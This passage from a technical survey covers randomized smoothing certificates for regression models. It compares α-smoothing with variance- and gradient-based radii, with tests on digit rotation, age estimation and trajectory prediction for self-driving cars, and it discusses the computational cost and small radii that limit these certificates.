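Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, use α-smoothing, a compromise between the average and the median. It discards the lowest and highest fraction α of the outputs and averages the rest. The result is the average of all the outputs when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half.

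The user first chooses an acceptance region around f(x), the original model's prediction. The researchers suggest that half a metre of error might be acceptable for a system that locates a camera in a scene 100 m across. Deriving the certificate then takes three steps.

1. Estimate pA, the probability that a noisy copy's output falls in the region.
2. Work out how far a perturbation could lower this probability. The answer is the classifier's formula again, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − R/σ).
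3. Find the probability that at most αn of the n outputs fall outside. Trimming then removes every output outside the region, and the average of the rest must lie inside it.

If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.97, a perturbation of up to 0.30 leaves at least 90% of the outputs in the region. With 50 noisy copies and α = 0.2, the method tolerates ten bad outputs, so the trimmed average is acceptable with probability of at least 0.99. One bad output could make an untrimmed average fail, and the chance that all 50 are good may be as low as 0.005.

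In tests on photographs of three Cambridge landmarks, α-smoothing lowered the certified median error of a camera-location system at every perturbation size. Some photographs with poor lighting or obstructed views received no certificate. The researchers estimated pA with only 75% confidence, which is low for a guarantee.

Like the method of Hammoudeh and Lowd, α-smoothing turns regression into classification, so an output just outside the region counts the same as one far outside it.

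### Radii from variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the plain average and control it through C, the variance of the outputs under the noise. A perturbation makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. The change in the average output equals the covariance between the outputs and the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the ratio's variance is e^(R²/σ²) − 1, so

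|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1)

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ gives the certified radius:

R = σ √log(1 + τ²/C)

With σ = 0.5, C = 4 and τ = 2, the radius is 0.5 × √log 2, or about 0.42. A smaller variance or a larger tolerance increases the radius.

The variance doesn't show how much of the variation comes from a steady slope. Zhang and Frank therefore add the gradient of the smoothed prediction. If G is the gradient's ℓ2 norm, the largest possible change is

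√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG

The last term is the change from the slope, and the first covers the rest of the change. R has no simple formula, so the method searches for the largest value that keeps the total below τ. With G = 1, a radius of 0.48 gives a total of 1.49 + 0.48 = 1.97, just under the tolerance of 2.

| Gradient norm G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.42 |
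| 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 |

A larger gradient does not always mean a smaller radius. At this noise level, a variance of 4 allows a gradient norm of at most 4, and only a linear function reaches that limit. Its prediction changes by exactly 4R in the worst direction, so the true radius is τ/4 = 0.50. The variance formula alone gives 0.42 because it must hold for every possible gradient norm, and the radius is smallest at a norm of about 3.33.

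The linear case also shows that smoothing does not always make a model harder to attack. The noise averages out, so g(x) = f(x), and the smoothed regression is as vulnerable as the original. Smoothing adds only the certificate, which the dual norm of the coefficients already provides.

### Rotated digits and ages

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10°. They used 100 test images and chose the best of five noise levels for each method. Because the output has a known range, their versions of the certificates also use that range and the average output.

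| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius | Correct within 10° and certified to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, without gradient | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| Variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |

Without the gradient, the new method did worse than α-smoothing, so the improvement comes from the gradient. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified nothing, because heavy noise scatters individual outputs well beyond 10° and leaves too few in the acceptance region, although their average can still be stable.

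The two methods are not entirely comparable. Both use a probability of 0.9, but in α-smoothing it is the chance that the output is acceptable, while in Zhang and Frank's method it is the statistical confidence in the radius. They also measure the change from different predictions.

A second test used a pretrained network that estimates age from photographs of faces, with a tolerance of six years. The mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of 100 faces. The best noise level was again 0.75. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is enough noise to hide most of a face. A model that returned nearly the same age for everyone would also have large radii, so these results should be read alongside the smoothed model's accuracy.

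To see how conservative the digit certificates were, Zhang and Frank attacked the model with PGD at σ = 0.5. On the 82 images where PGD succeeded, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the smallest successful perturbation averaged 0.504. On the other 18, PGD found no successful perturbation up to size 5. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the smallest successful perturbation PGD found, so part of the gap may come from PGD missing smaller ones.

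On two of the 100 images, PGD succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to errors in estimating the variance and gradient from a finite number of samples, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals are only reliable for large samples. In the example with the distant region, there is a 61% chance that none of 5,000 noisy copies reaches the region. If none does, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula certifies perturbations of any size. The classification method counts votes, which allows exact confidence limits for any number of samples.

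### Which prediction the certificate covers

Zhang and Frank guarantee that a perturbation δ moves the smoothed prediction by at most τ: |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ τ. α-smoothing guarantees that g(x + δ) probably stays near the original model's prediction, f(x), because its acceptance region surrounds f(x). The two guarantees can disagree because smoothing can make g(x) differ from f(x) even without an attack.

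Smoothing the one-input model f(x) = 10x² with σ = 0.5 gives g(x) = 10x² + 2.5, which is 2.5 too high everywhere. Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 changes g by only 0.1, so the smoothed prediction is very stable near 0. With a tolerance of 2, however, it never counts as close to the original prediction.

For an operator who uses the smoothed model g, the guarantee that matters is the stability of g. Closeness to the original model f matters more when f is the standard, as a validated physics model might be. Neither certificate protects someone who computes it but keeps using f.

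### Predicting where cars and pedestrians will go

Self-driving software predicts the paths of nearby people and vehicles from their recent positions. Bahari and colleagues certified three pedestrian models against perturbations with a combined ℓ2 size of up to 0.1 m over nine observed positions. For EqMotion, smoothing raised the average error in the final position only from 1.12 m to 1.14 m. The worst final error within the certified bounds was 2.07 m. The predicted path itself led to a collision in 10.6% of cases, but the certified area around it contained another pedestrian in 57%, so a planner that avoided every certified area would often have no available path.

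Certificates can also be based on distance from the true path. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as safe if its average distance from the true path is within a threshold, such as 2 m. Its certificate ensures that at least half of the noisy predictions stay safe, which is not quite the same as certifying the single path that the system returns. The certificate also requires knowing the true path in advance, so it can be used to test a model but not to drive with one.

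*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well smoothing works under attack instead of computing a certificate. The attacker drives another car and changes its recent motion in ways a real car could follow. The tests cover left turns in a driving simulator and traffic on German roundabouts, with two models and 20 noisy copies per prediction.

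The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true paths. The attack is limited to 1 m, and the noise is 0.25 m. It applies to positions for Trajectron++ and to control inputs, such as acceleration, for ADAPT.

| Model and data | No attack, original | No attack, smoothed | Attack, original | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
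| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, simulator | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four cases, though hardly at all in the first. On roundabouts, it nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error when there was no attack. Also training that model with control noise further lowered its error under attack, to 1.10 m.

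Badly chosen noise made predictions worse. On roundabouts, control noise of 1 m raised Trajectron++'s error under attack from 6.3 m to 10.1 m. In the simulator, position noise of 1 m raised ADAPT's error without an attack from 1.2 m to 6.6 m. The paper describes the attack as maximising the prediction model's error, but doesn't make clear whether the attacker took the smoothing into account. If not, an attacker who did could raise the error further.

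Averaging also causes problems when several futures are possible. An oncoming driver may turn left immediately or wait, and the average of the two paths is a path no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) groups similar predictions and smooths each group separately. In the paper's test on 200 simulator cases, a car went ahead if the predicted probability that the other would wait was above 95%. Both cars went ahead in 16.5% of cases with α-smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clustering.

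The clustered version is more cautious, but this measure doesn't penalize waiting, so a car that never went ahead would score 0%. A drone simulation gives better evidence because it counts both crashes and arrivals. The original controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights, α-smoothing in 41 and clustering in 10. Averaging can cause a crash because the average of steering left and steering right around an obstacle points straight at it.

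### Model calls, blur and small radii

Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. Bahari and colleagues used 100 model calls per prediction and Zhang and Frank used 5,000 for each face, while *TrajRS* used 10,000 in its main tests. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes computation time as the method's main weakness. The calls can run in parallel, and Bahari and colleagues needed less than 0.1 seconds for each 4.8-second path on one graphics card.

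Using fewer samples can also limit the radius. In *TrajRS*, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence limit on the share of safe predictions. Even if every sampled prediction is safe, p stays below one, so the radius can't exceed about 2.4σ with 1,000 samples or 3.2σ with 10,000.

More noise allows larger radii but removes detail that the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate at σ = 1. The effect on regression varies by model. In *TrajRS*, noise of 1 m nearly tripled one pedestrian model's error, from 0.21 m to 0.59 m, but lowered another's from 0.27 m to 0.21 m, perhaps because grouping the predictions removed some outliers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says that smoothing usually works well only if the model has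 trained on noisy inputs, which takes more computation and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

The radii are also small, especially for attacks that can change every input. Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, and the ℓ∞ radius that follows from it is √d times smaller, where d is the number of inputs. For the 784-pixel digits, an ℓ2 radius of 0.21 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0075. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two brightness levels out of 255. For a colour photograph of 480 by 854 pixels, the factor is about 1,100. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) note in *RS-Reg* that such radii tend towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

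### Stability without accuracy

A model that always predicts the same value has an unlimited certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about a classifier that always returns one class, and argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. Wrong predictions can have certificates, as can predictions for inputs an attacker has already altered.

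In regression, a certificate computed for an altered input still bounds how much the attacker changed the prediction, provided the attacker stayed within the certified radius. Suppose an operator receives x′ and certifies that the prediction changes by at most τ for all inputs within R of x′. If the original input x is within R of x′, its prediction is within τ of the one the operator sees. But the operator can't tell from the certificate whether x is that close. An attacker who can change the input by more than R can look for a more distant input where the model is stable but wrong.

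If the true value is known and stays the same, the error under attack cannot exceed the smoothed model's original error plus τ.
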